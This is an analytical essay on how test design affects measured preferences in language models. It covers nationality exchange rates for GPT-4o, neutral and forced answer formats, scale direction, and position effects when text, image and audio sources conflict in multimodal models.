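Suppose the gap is 2.3, the slope is 1 and the two variances add up to 1. The exchange rate is then 10, and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time. If the gap is instead 0.23 and the slope is 0.1, the exchange rate is still 10, but the model would choose the Japanese life only 59% of the time. It would also choose ten lives over one life from the same country only 59% of the time.

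An exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life can come from a strong preference between the countries, or from a slight one in a model that hardly responds to the number of lives. Either would be a defect in a system that gives advice about saving lives, but readers will probably assume the preference is strong. Researchers can prevent this misunderstanding by reporting, next to each exchange rate, how often the model chose each country when the numbers were equal.

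### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Some models chose the same letter in both orders of the options. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders, which turns these answers into an even split. They argue that this is the right interpretation because models use "always A" or "always B" to express indifference when the format gives them no other way. In pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended towards A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.

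They offer two pieces of evidence. First, across many models, the fitted scores predicted left-out choices much better when the team averaged over both orders. Second, when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both.

The improvement in fit is weak evidence for indifference, because averaging removes much of the position effect whatever its cause. Averaging would also make a model with real but modest preferences and a strong position bias easier to predict. The car example is better evidence, because it shows that GPT-4o's choices followed the content once the difference was large enough. But the steps were so large that a model that valued the car at $5,000, and whose position bias outweighed a moderate preference, could have given the same six answers.

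This uncertainty doesn't help explain away the ranking in the dispute about lives. Averaging shrinks preferences, so it may have hidden differences between countries, but it would not have created them.

### Adding a midpoint

Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They used GPT-4o, the same 11 countries and nearly the same prompt, but each option now saved the life of one person. They tested all 55 pairs of countries in both directions and averaged three trials. In one condition, the model answered on a five-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle. The other condition removed the midpoint, leaving four points.

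On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison, so every country averaged exactly 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the four-point scale, the scores differed between countries, producing a ranking.

Position alone cannot explain this ranking, because the team tested each pair in both directions. Unless the differences were due to chance, GPT-4o was responding to the countries. But the scale exaggerates weak leanings. The mildest answer, "somewhat prefer", is a sixth of the scale away from the centre, so a tiny but consistent lean would count as much as a moderate one.

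The two studies also measure different things. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and always compared one life with one other. Mazeika and colleagues calculated ratios from choices between groups of different sizes. As Khan and colleagues acknowledge, their four-point result reproduces only the general finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. They did not test the ten-to-one ratio.

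Mazeika and colleagues had run many robustness checks. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, replaced A and B with other labels, and placed the question after long passages of software engineering text. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated highly across these versions. But every version still required a choice between two options, so the checks could not reveal an effect of forcing a choice. The conference version of their paper moves the exchange rates to an appendix and does not cite Khan and colleagues' test.

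### What a neutral answer can hide

Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o values lives equally when it has the option of neutrality. The result supports the narrower claim that its answers express no preference when that option is available. Developers train models to avoid discriminating between groups, and a model could learn to give the neutral answer to any question about nationality while still leaning one way when it has to choose. A model that valued all lives equally would give the same neutral answers, so the five-point scale can't distinguish the two.

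Other models also often give neutral answers. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, two at a time. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers also asked the models which of two actions to take in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. With neutral answers available, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose an action, while versions of an 8B Mistral model were neutral on nearly every dilemma. Differences this large between model families may reflect how developers trained the models to handle neutral options as much as what the models prefer.

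The same experiment provides some evidence that forced choices contain real information. The researchers ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from the direct comparisons and once from the dilemmas, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice and about 0.7 when only the direct comparisons allowed neutral answers. It rose for many other models too. Removing the comparisons on which a model was neutral apparently left its stronger preferences, and these matched its forced choices in the dilemmas, which would be unlikely if those choices were random.

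When both tests allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This doesn't show that they had no preferences. The researchers ignored neutral answers when they built the rankings, so a model that is neutral on 90% of the 120 pairs of values leaves only 12 comparisons for ranking 16 values. They warn that the few remaining choices are an unreliable summary of the model's behaviour.

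Depending on the test, a neutral option can filter out choices that a model made only because it had to, or it can remove most of the evidence of a preference. It removed all of that evidence in the test of GPT-4o on the 11 countries, and we would need a different test to find out what the neutral answer meant.

### Testing for indifference

A researcher can test for indifference by slightly improving one option, then the other, and seeing whether the respondent chooses the improved option each time. A person who is exactly indifferent between two holidays should choose whichever one comes with a free dinner. A person who slightly prefers the first holiday may still choose it when the dinner comes with the second, and someone who refuses to compare them may refuse with or without the dinner.

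The car example is a rough version of this test. A finer version would vary the sum in small steps around $3,000 and record the probability of each answer, since the letters alone can mask a preference. If GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000, the log-odds of choosing the money, averaged over the two orders, should be close to zero at that sum, rise with larger sums and fall with smaller ones. If they are well above or below zero at $3,000, the repeated letter masked a preference.

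Neither team ran such a test for the value of lives. It would combine the neutral option from one study with the varying numbers from the other. On the five-point scale, the model might compare ten people from Japan with eleven from the United States, and then eleven from Japan with ten from the United States. If it prefers the larger group both times, its earlier neutral answers probably meant that it valued the lives equally, at least to within one life in ten. If it moves from the midpoint toward the larger group at twelve Japanese people against ten Americans, but only at fifty Americans against ten Japanese people, it favors Japanese lives in a way that the equal comparison concealed.

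A third possible result is that the model still answers "no preference" when the choice is between saving one person and saving a hundred. Its neutral answers would then be hard to interpret as judgements that the options were equally good. It would seem more likely that the model was declining to compare people at all. Mazeika and colleagues note a related possibility, that an agent may not decide between some pairs. But a forced choice records either a preference or an even split, so it cannot represent an undecided pair.

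### Hearing good news or choosing whom to save

The wording of the original question makes the exchange rates harder to interpret. The prompt asked GPT-4o to compare two observations about the world, without stating that choosing one group meant losing the other. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. News that doctors saved someone in a country is also evidence about conditions there, and the model may respond to that as well as to the person's survival.

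In an online discussion of the paper, one critic reran the team's published code on GPT-4o, changing the prompt so that each option explicitly stated who would be saved and who would die. The exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about 6.2:1 to about 1.7:1, and the rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9:1 to 1.4:1. Nigerian lives still ranked above Japanese ones, and Japanese lives above American ones.

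The paper's first author replied that the team had meant the prompt to compare pieces of news against an assumed background, and that a prompt spelling out the deaths described different states of the world. He also said that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues list a related limitation. Each model can assume its own background state, which makes scores from different models hard to compare, although the team found little distortion in practice.

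The reply is a reasonable defence of the method, since the questions in the two prompts differ somewhat. But it weakens the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because a trade saves one group at the expense of the other, and the explicit prompt is closer to that situation. On the evidence so far, GPT-4o's forced choices depended on nationality, and part of the ranking stayed the same when the wording changed. The size of the difference varied greatly with the wording, and the model expressed no difference when it could answer "no preference". These results cover only GPT-4o, not newer models.

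### Reversed scales and written-out answers

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues raised similar concerns about forcing models to answer political questionnaires. Khan and colleagues cite the paper's finding that small changes in wording could move a model's answers by more than the differences between the preferences under study.

Khan and colleagues looked for similar effects using 180 questions from a large set of international opinion surveys. The questions had four-point answer scales and complete data from 15 countries. They put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They varied the direction of the scale, so that on a question about religion, 1 could mean "very important" or "not at all important". They also varied whether the model had to answer with a number or copy out the text of its answer.

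Neither change affects the meaning of the question, so a difference in the answers is an artefact. Both changes significantly shifted the answers of all five models. The average shift often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so an average shift of 0.114 is equivalent to moving about a third of the answers one step in the same direction. People within a country usually differ from one another far more than national averages do, but national averages are the right comparison here because these surveys are usually used to support claims about which countries a model resembles. If a researcher reports that a model's opinions are closer to Germany's than to Brazil's, reversing the answer scale could be enough to change the finding.

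### Six hundred pairs of cover letters

Besides asking the five models about values directly in survey questions, Khan and colleagues had them assess job applications, a practical task in which cultural preferences might influence their judgement. They used GPT-4o to rewrite real cover letters for technology jobs, each in two opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist. They made 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. If a model consistently rated one tone higher, that would count as a cultural preference.

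They then varied four features of the test:

- **Joint or separate rating.** The models either stated a preference between the two letters or rated each letter by itself.
- **Scale length.** The scale had four, five or six points, and only the five-point version included a neutral answer.
- **Assigned role.** The prompt told the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.
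- **Required reasoning.** The model gave only a rating, or also two or three sentences of explanation.

The table shows the effect sizes, with an asterisk where the probability of an effect that large arising by chance was below 0.01. The effect size is a weighted difference between two averages for rating method and reasoning, and a standard deviation among three averages for scale length and role. This makes the figures easier to compare within a column than between columns.

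| Cultural dimension | Joint or separate rating | Scale length | Assigned role | Required reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
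| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Scale length is the change that comes closest to being irrelevant, and its effects were small on every dimension. In the nationality test, by contrast, a midpoint made the whole ranking disappear. The two letters in a pair differed in tone, which gave the models something to judge. The midpoint may matter most when a model has a weak view or has learned to avoid expressing one.

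Assigning a role is less clearly irrelevant. Khan and colleagues chose roles that they thought should not lead to different views of a letter's quality. But only the hiring manager prompt included the detail that the organisation was "focused on improvement and progress". A manager at such an organisation might reasonably favour applicants who think about the long term and tolerate uncertainty, and the role had its largest effects on these two dimensions. Some of the effect could therefore be a sensible response to the prompt. A fairer test would have described the same organisation in all three prompts.

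Joint ratings also draw attention to how two letters differ, whereas separate ratings measure whether each letter is good enough. Two strong letters can therefore both deserve the top rating even if one is slightly better. Khan and colleagues point out that people's preferences can also reverse between the two methods. A difference between the methods is a reason to state which one produced a result, but it does not alone make either result an artefact.

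Requiring reasoning had the largest effect in the table, on long- or short-term orientation. The new ratings may be better if the models considered the letters more carefully before rating them, but it is unclear whether they did. Although the prompt asked for reasoning first, its answer template put the rating above the reasoning. If a model followed the template, it explained its rating only after giving it, so the change in ratings would have come from the added instruction and not from the written explanation.

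Power distance was stable across almost all of these changes. Only scale length had a statistically significant effect on it, and that effect was small (0.046). The effect of format therefore depended on the topic as well as the kind of change, so a format that was harmless for one preference may not be harmless for another.

### Free-form and structured answers

Developers often make a model answer in a fixed format such as JSON so that a program can read the answer. This is called structured output, and it can restrict the model to a list of permitted answers. The alternative is to let the model reply freely and then work out which option it chose.

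An informal experiment published online compared these methods on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 12 tasks. Ten were the five tasks that Claude Opus 4 had liked most and the five it had liked least in an earlier test by Anthropic. The favourites included designing a deep-sea creature and writing a short philosophical poem, and the least favourite included denying the Holocaust and sabotaging nuclear power plants. The other two tasks were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The experimenter asked the models which of two tasks they would choose, but did not make them carry it out. He or she then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the choices and set the score of "Do nothing" to zero.

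Whether a task scored above or below "Do nothing" did not depend on the format or the model, but the distances between scores did. For some tasks, the difference between formats was probably too large to be due to chance. A finding that a model would rather do nothing than help build a biological weapon therefore held across formats and models, but estimates of how *much* more it disliked one task than another depended on the format.

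Part of the reason is that free-form replies allowed the models to refuse. When both tasks were harmful, the models often declined to choose, which left little data for ranking harmful tasks against each other. Structured output produced that data by requiring an answer. But if a model refuses both Holocaust denial and nuclear sabotage whenever it can, a forced ranking doesn't show which it would rather do in ordinary use. The refusal is more informative, and structured output made it impossible.

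The free-form format also gave the model room to reason before it chose, since replies could run to 1,000 tokens, while structured output required only the choice. A smaller model interpreted the free-form replies, which could have introduced errors. To isolate the effect of being able to refuse, a researcher could keep the structured format and add "neither" to the permitted answers. Allowing a free-form explanation before the structured answer would separately test the effect of reasoning.

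## Do multimodal models trust text, images, or whatever comes last?

In early tests, most multimodal models favoured text over images when the two conflicted. When later tests varied the order of the two, many models favoured whichever came last. But two LLaVA models follow text in either order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows images in either order, though on one of two question sets it favours them by only a few percentage points.

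### Early evidence for a preference for text

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each question came with an image and a piece of text that was accurate, false or irrelevant. For a photograph of a pizza with green pepper, the false text described broccoli. A sentence before the text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

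The team recorded what each model answered from the image alone and from the text alone, and kept the questions on which these two answers differed. They then measured which answer the model gave when it had both sources:

text preference ratio = T / (T + I)

T is the share of answers that match the text-only answer, and I is the share that match the image-only answer. On photographs with false descriptions, the ratio was 85.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 82.7% for Claude Haiku, 27.1% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for Claude Sonnet. The false descriptions cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79% to 29%. Deng and colleagues called this pattern "blind faith in text", although in their results it was much weaker in the two strongest proprietary models.

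The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was only 29% on the same photographs, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 51%. Many of its wrong answers presumably matched neither source, so the ratio understates the harm from the false text.

In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a more controlled test of 2,000 conflicts between a photograph and a short text. In one, the photograph shows a cake in the shape of a fire truck and the text describes a police car. Three people checked each item, and every model answered more than 95% of the questions correctly when given only the photograph or only the text. So a model that followed the text could usually read the image too.

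Each question had two possible answers. The team asked it twice, once with the answers in each order, and discarded it if the model changed its choice. The vision ratio is the share of the remaining answers that followed the image. Across 21 models it ranged from 8.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 81.5% for InternVL3-78B, and most models scored below 50%. Within each model family, larger models followed the image more. In a comparison of ten models, the vision ratio had a rank correlation of 0.964 with average scores on general tests of image understanding.

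The two studies differ on how much instructions help. When Deng and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text, its text preference ratio fell only from 16.8% to 14.2%. When Zhang and colleagues told InternVL3-14B to answer from the image, the share of its answers that followed the image rose from 46% to 88%. The same kind of instruction raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's share from 7% to 16%.

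Neither study settles whether the text's place in the prompt gave it an advantage. Zhang and colleagues swapped the answer options, but their published examples always show the image first, then the text, then the question. Deng and colleagues varied the order of the sources for only one model, Phi-3.5. It followed the text more when the text came first, the opposite of what most later tests found.

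### One passage, as text or as an image

A photograph and a description differ in content as well as format. Lee and colleagues removed the difference in content by presenting the same passage as ordinary text and as a plain black-on-white image of that text. They tested 13 models on questions from two datasets. ConflictQA contains passages that a language model wrote to support a particular answer, and NQ-SWAP contains real passages in which another name or term replaces the correct answer.

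The check of stored knowledge reduced ConflictQA's 9,544 questions to 4,049 for GPT-4o and 589 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. A model's following rate for a source is the share of the remaining questions on which all three of its replies matched that source. The gap G between the two rates is positive when the model follows the image more.

The text preference ratio and the vision ratio measure nearly the same thing as G on a different scale. A text preference ratio of 85.5% corresponds to a G of −71, and a vision ratio of 81.5% to a G of +63.

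In the single-source test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage much more often when it was an image than when it was text, with a G of +42.86 on ConflictQA and +22.63 on NQ-SWAP. Combining G with the plain percentage-point difference shows that Claude followed the passage on about 53% of ConflictQA questions when it was an image and 21% when it was text. GPT-5.4 also followed images more on both datasets, while both LLaVA models followed text more, with gaps between −5 and −34.

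Of the 26 gaps, 18 favoured the image. But eight of those were smaller than five percentage points, so the format made little difference for many of the open models when there was only one passage.

### Two sources in both orders

Lee and colleagues ran the two-source test with the image first and with the image last, always placing the question after both sources. The table gives G for each model.

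| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, image last | NQ-SWAP, image first | NQ-SWAP, image last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.41 | 84.62 | 4.26 | 19.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.80 | 63.37 | 4.38 | 6.92 |
| GPT-4o | 4.40 (doubtful) | −19.05 | 6.89 | 4.80 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38.24 | 79.25 | −55.51 | 10.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −42.64 | 43.77 | −5.64 | 33.50 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 5.42 | 26.36 | −26.18 | −42.27 |
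| OmniVinci | −64.66 | 86.58 | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −19.37 | 65.61 | −11.87 | 16.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.98 | 73.82 | 33.10 (doubtful) | 29.51 |
| InternVL3-38B | −21.32 | 84.87 | −40.04 | 42.92 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.03 | 58.77 | −47.25 | 21.58 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.64 | −85.65 | −31.38 | −43.28 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −95.45 | −94.86 | −78.76 | −75.67 |

The sign of G changed with the order for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-SWAP. In 12 of the 14 reversals, the model favoured whichever source came last. The exceptions were GPT-4o on ConflictQA and OmniVinci on NQ-SWAP, though OmniVinci's two rates there differed by less than a percentage point in either order. The order effects were generally larger on ConflictQA, where the competing passages share less text.

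Two G values conflict with the paper's table of percentage-point differences. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NQ-SWAP with the image first, G is positive, but the table gives −20.18 points. If the negative figure is correct, this model also reverses towards the last source, and the count for NQ-SWAP rises to seven. For GPT-4o on ConflictQA with the image first, G is 4.40 and the table gives 15 points. For both to be right, the model's two following rates would have to add up to 341%, which is impossible. Both figures are positive, so this error does not affect the count.

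The team also counted how often each model switched between following the text and following the image on the same question when the order changed. The two LLaVA models switched on about 1% of questions or fewer in both datasets. OmniVinci and InternVL3-8B each switched on 67% of questions in ConflictQA. In NQ-SWAP, OmniVinci switched on 34% of questions, but its overall gap stayed near zero because switches towards the image and towards the text nearly cancelled out.

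### How the gap G can mislead

Because G is a relative measure, the same difference in percentage points can produce very different values. A model that follows the image at a rate of 3% and the text at a rate of 1% has a G of 50, while a model with rates of 60% and 58% has a G of 1.7.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image less often on NQ-SWAP when the image came last, even though its G rose from 4.26 to 19.38, which suggests a clear shift towards the image. The difference between the image and text rates rose only from 2.09 to 4.28 percentage points. These figures imply that Claude followed the image on about 13% of questions instead of 26%, and the text on about 9% instead of 23%. G rose because the text rate fell more than the image rate.

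Requiring all three replies to match can also widen the gap, so a moderate preference can produce a large G. Suppose a model follows the image in 60% of its replies and the text in 40%, and its replies are independent. All three replies will follow the image 21.6% of the time and the text 6.4% of the time, which makes G 54. G would be 20 if it were calculated from single replies. The direction of the preference is the same either way.

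The percentage-point differences confirm the main results on ConflictQA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the image 63 points more often than the text when the image came last, and followed the text 59 points more often when the image came first. These figures come from only 135 pairs of passages, with each passage shown both as text and as an image, but the effects are large.

### Swapping only the two sources

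*Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of order. Its examples resemble everyday requests in which a user attaches a file and describes it wrongly. A user might attach a chart that ranks Method B first but write that Method A did best, or attach a recording that puts a meeting at 9 a.m. but write that it is at 8 a.m.

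Each prompt began with an instruction to answer from the attachment. The attachment and the user's description came next, in either order, followed by the question and two answer options. The wording was the same in both orders, and the team counterbalanced the labels A and B.

The experiment tested three vision models on 240 photographs from each of two image datasets, and three speech models on 240 recordings from each of two speech datasets. Where possible, the false description changed only one fact, such as the colour of a cup. Given only the photograph or recording, the models chose the correct answer between 88.3% and 99.4% of the time, so they could nearly always identify the relevant fact without a description.

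A false description often overrode the attachment whichever came first, but putting the attachment last raised the share of answers that followed it by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

This rise could have come from a general benefit of putting the attachment near the question. To check, Li and colleagues repeated the swap with accurate descriptions and with unrelated ones. With accurate descriptions, the order usually made almost no difference. With unrelated descriptions, moving the attachment to the end changed the result by between −2.1 and +5.8 points. After they subtracted these changes, the effect under conflict was still 9.4 to 28.8 points.

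The subtraction has a weakness, because models given an unrelated description already answered most questions correctly and had little room to improve. On the speech dataset Fluent Speech Commands, placing the recording last raised Qwen2-Audio's score from 89.8% to 95.6% with unrelated text and from 20.2% to 47.7% with conflicting text. The gains differ greatly in percentage points (5.8 and 27.5) but much less in log-odds (0.90 and 1.28), so a general benefit of placing the recording last might explain much of the effect here. Such a benefit can't explain the result for Idefics3 on VQAv2 photographs, where order made no difference with unrelated text but changed the answer rate by 28.1 points with conflicting text.

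The team also tested whether models favour the last of any two sources. They removed the image and gave the vision models one true and one false text. Moving the true text to the end changed the result by between −11.4 and +55.6 points, so the order of two texts had no consistent effect. Instructing the models to prioritise the image when sources conflicted left 89% to 145% of the original order effect in the vision tests. Qwen2-Audio showed an order effect of 33.3 points when it gave free-form replies, so the effect did not require the two-option format.

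### Separating the source from its position

The log-odds arithmetic for position bias in forced choices also works when each item is tested in both orders. Let s be the model's pull towards the image regardless of position, and p the effect of position. The log-odds of following the image are then s − p when it comes first and s + p when it comes last. On GQA, one of the photograph datasets, Idefics3 followed the image 41.0% of the time when it came first and 67.7% when it came last. The log-odds are −0.36 and +0.74, so s is 0.19 and p is 0.55. Without the effect of position, the model would have followed the image about 55% of the time. A researcher who tested only one order would have reported either a preference for text or a clear preference for images, depending on the order.

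Applying the same calculation to all 12 combinations gives the following results.

| Dataset | Model | Attachment first | Attachment last | Source term s | Position term p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (images) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.3% | 45.0% | −0.57 | 0.36 |
| | Idefics3-8B | 41.0% | 67.7% | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| | Pixtral-12B | 23.5% | 35.6% | −0.89 | 0.29 |
| VQAv2 (images) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.0% | 85.0% | 1.29 | 0.44 |
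| | Idefics3-8B | 66.9% | 95.0% | 1.82 | 1.12 |
| | Pixtral-12B | 61.7% | 75.8% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Fluent Speech Commands | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 20.2% | 47.7% | −0.73 | 0.64 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.7% | 53.8% | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| | Phi-4 Multimodal | 27.3% | 53.3% | −0.42 | 0.56 |
| SLURP (speech) | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.0% | 31.3% | −1.77 | 0.98 |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 19.4% | 29.2% | −1.16 | 0.27 |
| | Phi-4 Multimodal | 15.0% | 29.2% | −1.31 | 0.42 |

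The position term is positive in every case, while the source term ranges from strongly favouring the text to strongly favouring the attachment. Order changed which source a model usually followed in only three of the 12 cases, those where p is larger than s in absolute value. The source term also differs between datasets for the same model. All three vision models followed images much more on VQAv2 than on GQA.

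The source term does not purely measure modality preference in this experiment, because the prompt told the model to answer from the attachment. A positive value could reflect this instruction as well as a preference for images. The negative values are striking because they go against the instruction. Even when the recording came last, Qwen2-Audio followed it on only 31% of the SLURP questions.

Li and colleagues report a different log-odds measure, which is 3.83 for Idefics3 on GQA. For each question, they measure the change in the log-odds of the image's answer against the text's answer, then average these changes. A question on which the log-odds move from −5 to −1 counts as a change of 4, even though the text answer is still more probable. The table's terms are calculated from the final answer rates, so they are not comparable with the 3.83.

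### When the instructions move with the text

These results seem to contradict the finding that Phi-3.5 followed text more when the text came first. Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the prompts Deng and colleagues had used. In that test, the image changed places with a block containing the description, the task instructions and the warning about possible errors, so the positions of the instructions and the warning changed too.

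To test whether this mattered, the team first applied the older prompts to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and reproduced the earlier pattern. On 1,000 questions, moving the image to the end lowered the share of image-based answers from 42.6% to 28.9%. They then used their own prompts, which had no warning and kept the instruction at the start, on 807 questions that the model could answer correctly from either source alone. In this test, moving the image to the end raised the share from 14.9% to 32.6%.

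The new prompts differed from the old ones in several ways, including the answer format. For the most informative comparison, the team therefore kept the original instructions and warning but always placed both before the two sources. Fixing the position of the instructions reversed the apparent effect of order. On the same questions, moving the image to the end lowered the share of image-based answers by 28.6 percentage points when the instructions also moved, but raised it by 9.5 points when they stayed in place.

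A plausible explanation is that the warning has more influence when it is close to the question. When the text came last, the older layout put the warning after the image and near the question, where it may have made the model more cautious about the text. When the image came last, it separated the warning from the question. Both effects would work against any advantage of coming last. The experiment moved the instructions and warning together, so it can't show which of them caused the change. It also used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so it casts doubt on the earlier result for Phi-3.5 but doesn't directly overturn it.

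Using the same layout for every item avoids this problem but hides the effect of order. Li and colleagues showed this with an audio benchmark that always placed the recording before the text. On its vocal sound classification task, the model's answers followed the recording 12.7% of the time in the original order and 64.0% of the time in the reverse order, with the warning still in place. Testing only the original order would have suggested that the model almost always followed the text over the recording.

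### Tests in which the last source does not win

*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicts between an image, a recording and a text. The image was either a photograph or a picture of a written statement, and the recording was either a natural sound or a spoken statement. The questions were open, so a model could also point out that the sources disagreed. In the main test, the image always came first and the text last, just before the question. Models still followed the image most often in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four types of evidence.

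The team then tested all six orders on two of the models. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed each source most often when that source came last. When all three sources were statements, it followed the image in 12.2% of replies when the image came first and 44.0% when it came last. For Gemma 4 E4B, the effect of order depended on what the image contained. With a written statement in the image and a natural sound in the recording, the model followed the image 76.3% of the time when the image came first and 42.1% when it came last. With a photograph in place of the written statement, it followed the image slightly more often when the image came last.

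Averaged over the six orders, the models followed the image more often than either of the other two sources in all eight combinations of model and evidence type. In two of these combinations, both with Qwen2.5-Omni and written images, the most common response was to report the conflict or list all the sources without choosing. Order had a large effect on both models, but it did not explain their tendency to follow images.

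*Lost at the End* (2026) found a different pattern when multimodal models answered questions about images using many retrieved passages, only one of which was useful. In five of six combinations of model and dataset, the models did better when the useful passage came early and gained nothing from having it at the end. A rule that the last source wins would predict these results poorly, but this test differs from one in which two sources give equally explicit rival answers, because the other passages here are only distractions.

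Models also answer differently depending on what comes before the image. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) tested seven models on prompts that contained no conflicting evidence. Moving the image from before the instruction to just after it changed only 4.2% of answers. Moving it to the end, after the question and answer options, changed 41.0% and lowered average accuracy from 70.8% to 52.2%. In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) found that three models did better on three benchmarks when the image came before the question than when it came after.

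An image can therefore gain influence when it is placed after a competing text, and lose influence when it is placed after the question. Li et al. and Lee et al. kept the question after both the image and the text, so swapping the two sources avoided the second effect. If a study describes its layout only as "image last", readers can't tell whether the image came before or after the question, and that difference could reverse the result.

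### Is modality preference only an artefact?

Lee and colleagues conclude that modality preference is better understood as "an artifact of the evaluation setup" than as a fixed property of a model, and they describe the preferred format in the two-source test as essentially arbitrary. The reversals partly support this conclusion, because a score from a single order is weak evidence of what the Qwen or InternVL3 models prefer. But 12 of the 14 reversals go the same way, so the pattern is not arbitrary.

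Splitting the gap into source and position terms helps distinguish the models. G depends only on the ratio of the rates at which a model follows the image and the text, so the log-odds of following the image instead of the text are ln((100 + G)/(100 − G)). The table shows this split for the ConflictQA gaps. Requiring three matching replies inflates both terms, so only their relative size is informative.

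| Model | Source term (positive = image) | Position term (positive = last source) | Same source favoured in both orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.33 | 0.16 | yes, the image |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.73 | yes, the image, but barely when it comes first |
| InternVL3-38B | 1.04 | 1.47 | no |
| OmniVinci | 0.55 | 2.09 | no |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.10 | 1.79 | no |
| InternVL3-8B | −0.99 | 2.33 | no |
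| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −2.43 | −0.13 | yes, the text |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −3.70 | 0.06 | yes, the text |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the source term is close to zero and position explains nearly everything, so the model's apparent preference for text or images seems to be an artefact. InternVL3-38B has a clear preference for the image, but position can outweigh it, just as a strong position bias can mask a preference between two tasks.

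The LLaVA models are the clearest evidence that a preference for text isn't purely an artefact of the test. When LLaVA-v1.6-7B was given a single passage on ConflictQA, it followed the passage on about 77% of questions when it was an image and 93% when it was text. When an image and a text competed, with the image first, the model followed the image on about 2% of questions and the text on 90%. It is therefore unlikely that the model followed the text because it couldn't read the image. Zhang and colleagues also found a low vision ratio for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, another name for the same model, even though they used photographs.

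Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also consistent, favoring the image over the text in both orders and on both datasets. On ConflictQA it followed the image about 34 percentage points more often than the text when the image came first, and 28 points more often when the image came last. On NQ-SWAP the gap was only two to four points. These results support a substantial image preference on ConflictQA, but at most a slight one on NQ-SWAP.

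A position effect can also be a regular property of a model. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B leaned towards the last source when they tested it with rendered passages. Li and colleagues found the same with speech, as did Piao and colleagues with three competing sources. This tendency is an artefact in a test of whether the model prefers text or images, but it is useful to know for a developer deciding where to put a user's recording in a prompt.

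Testing both orders of text and image does not remove every influence of the setup, because a model's preference can also depend on which passages the researchers use. MiniCPM-o 2.6 favoured the image in both orders on ConflictQA but the text in both orders on NQ-SWAP.

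## Does the look of the evidence matter?

A model given a passage as ordinary text receives the same tokens whatever font the researcher sees on screen. If the passage is given as a picture, someone has to choose its font, size, colours and resolution, and the model's software then resizes the picture and cuts it into pieces. A finding that a model prefers images to text is therefore always about images with a particular look.

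The look of an image can change a result by making the words harder to read (legibility) or by drawing attention to some of them (emphasis). The model's software can also change the image before the model receives it (preprocessing). These three effects need separate tests, because a model that cannot read a passage has a different problem from one that follows highlighted text.

### From a passage to a grid of patches

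Lee and colleagues used a short program to draw their images as black text on white, in DejaVu Sans at size 24. The program started a new line whenever the text reached a width of 800 pixels, so longer passages produced taller images.

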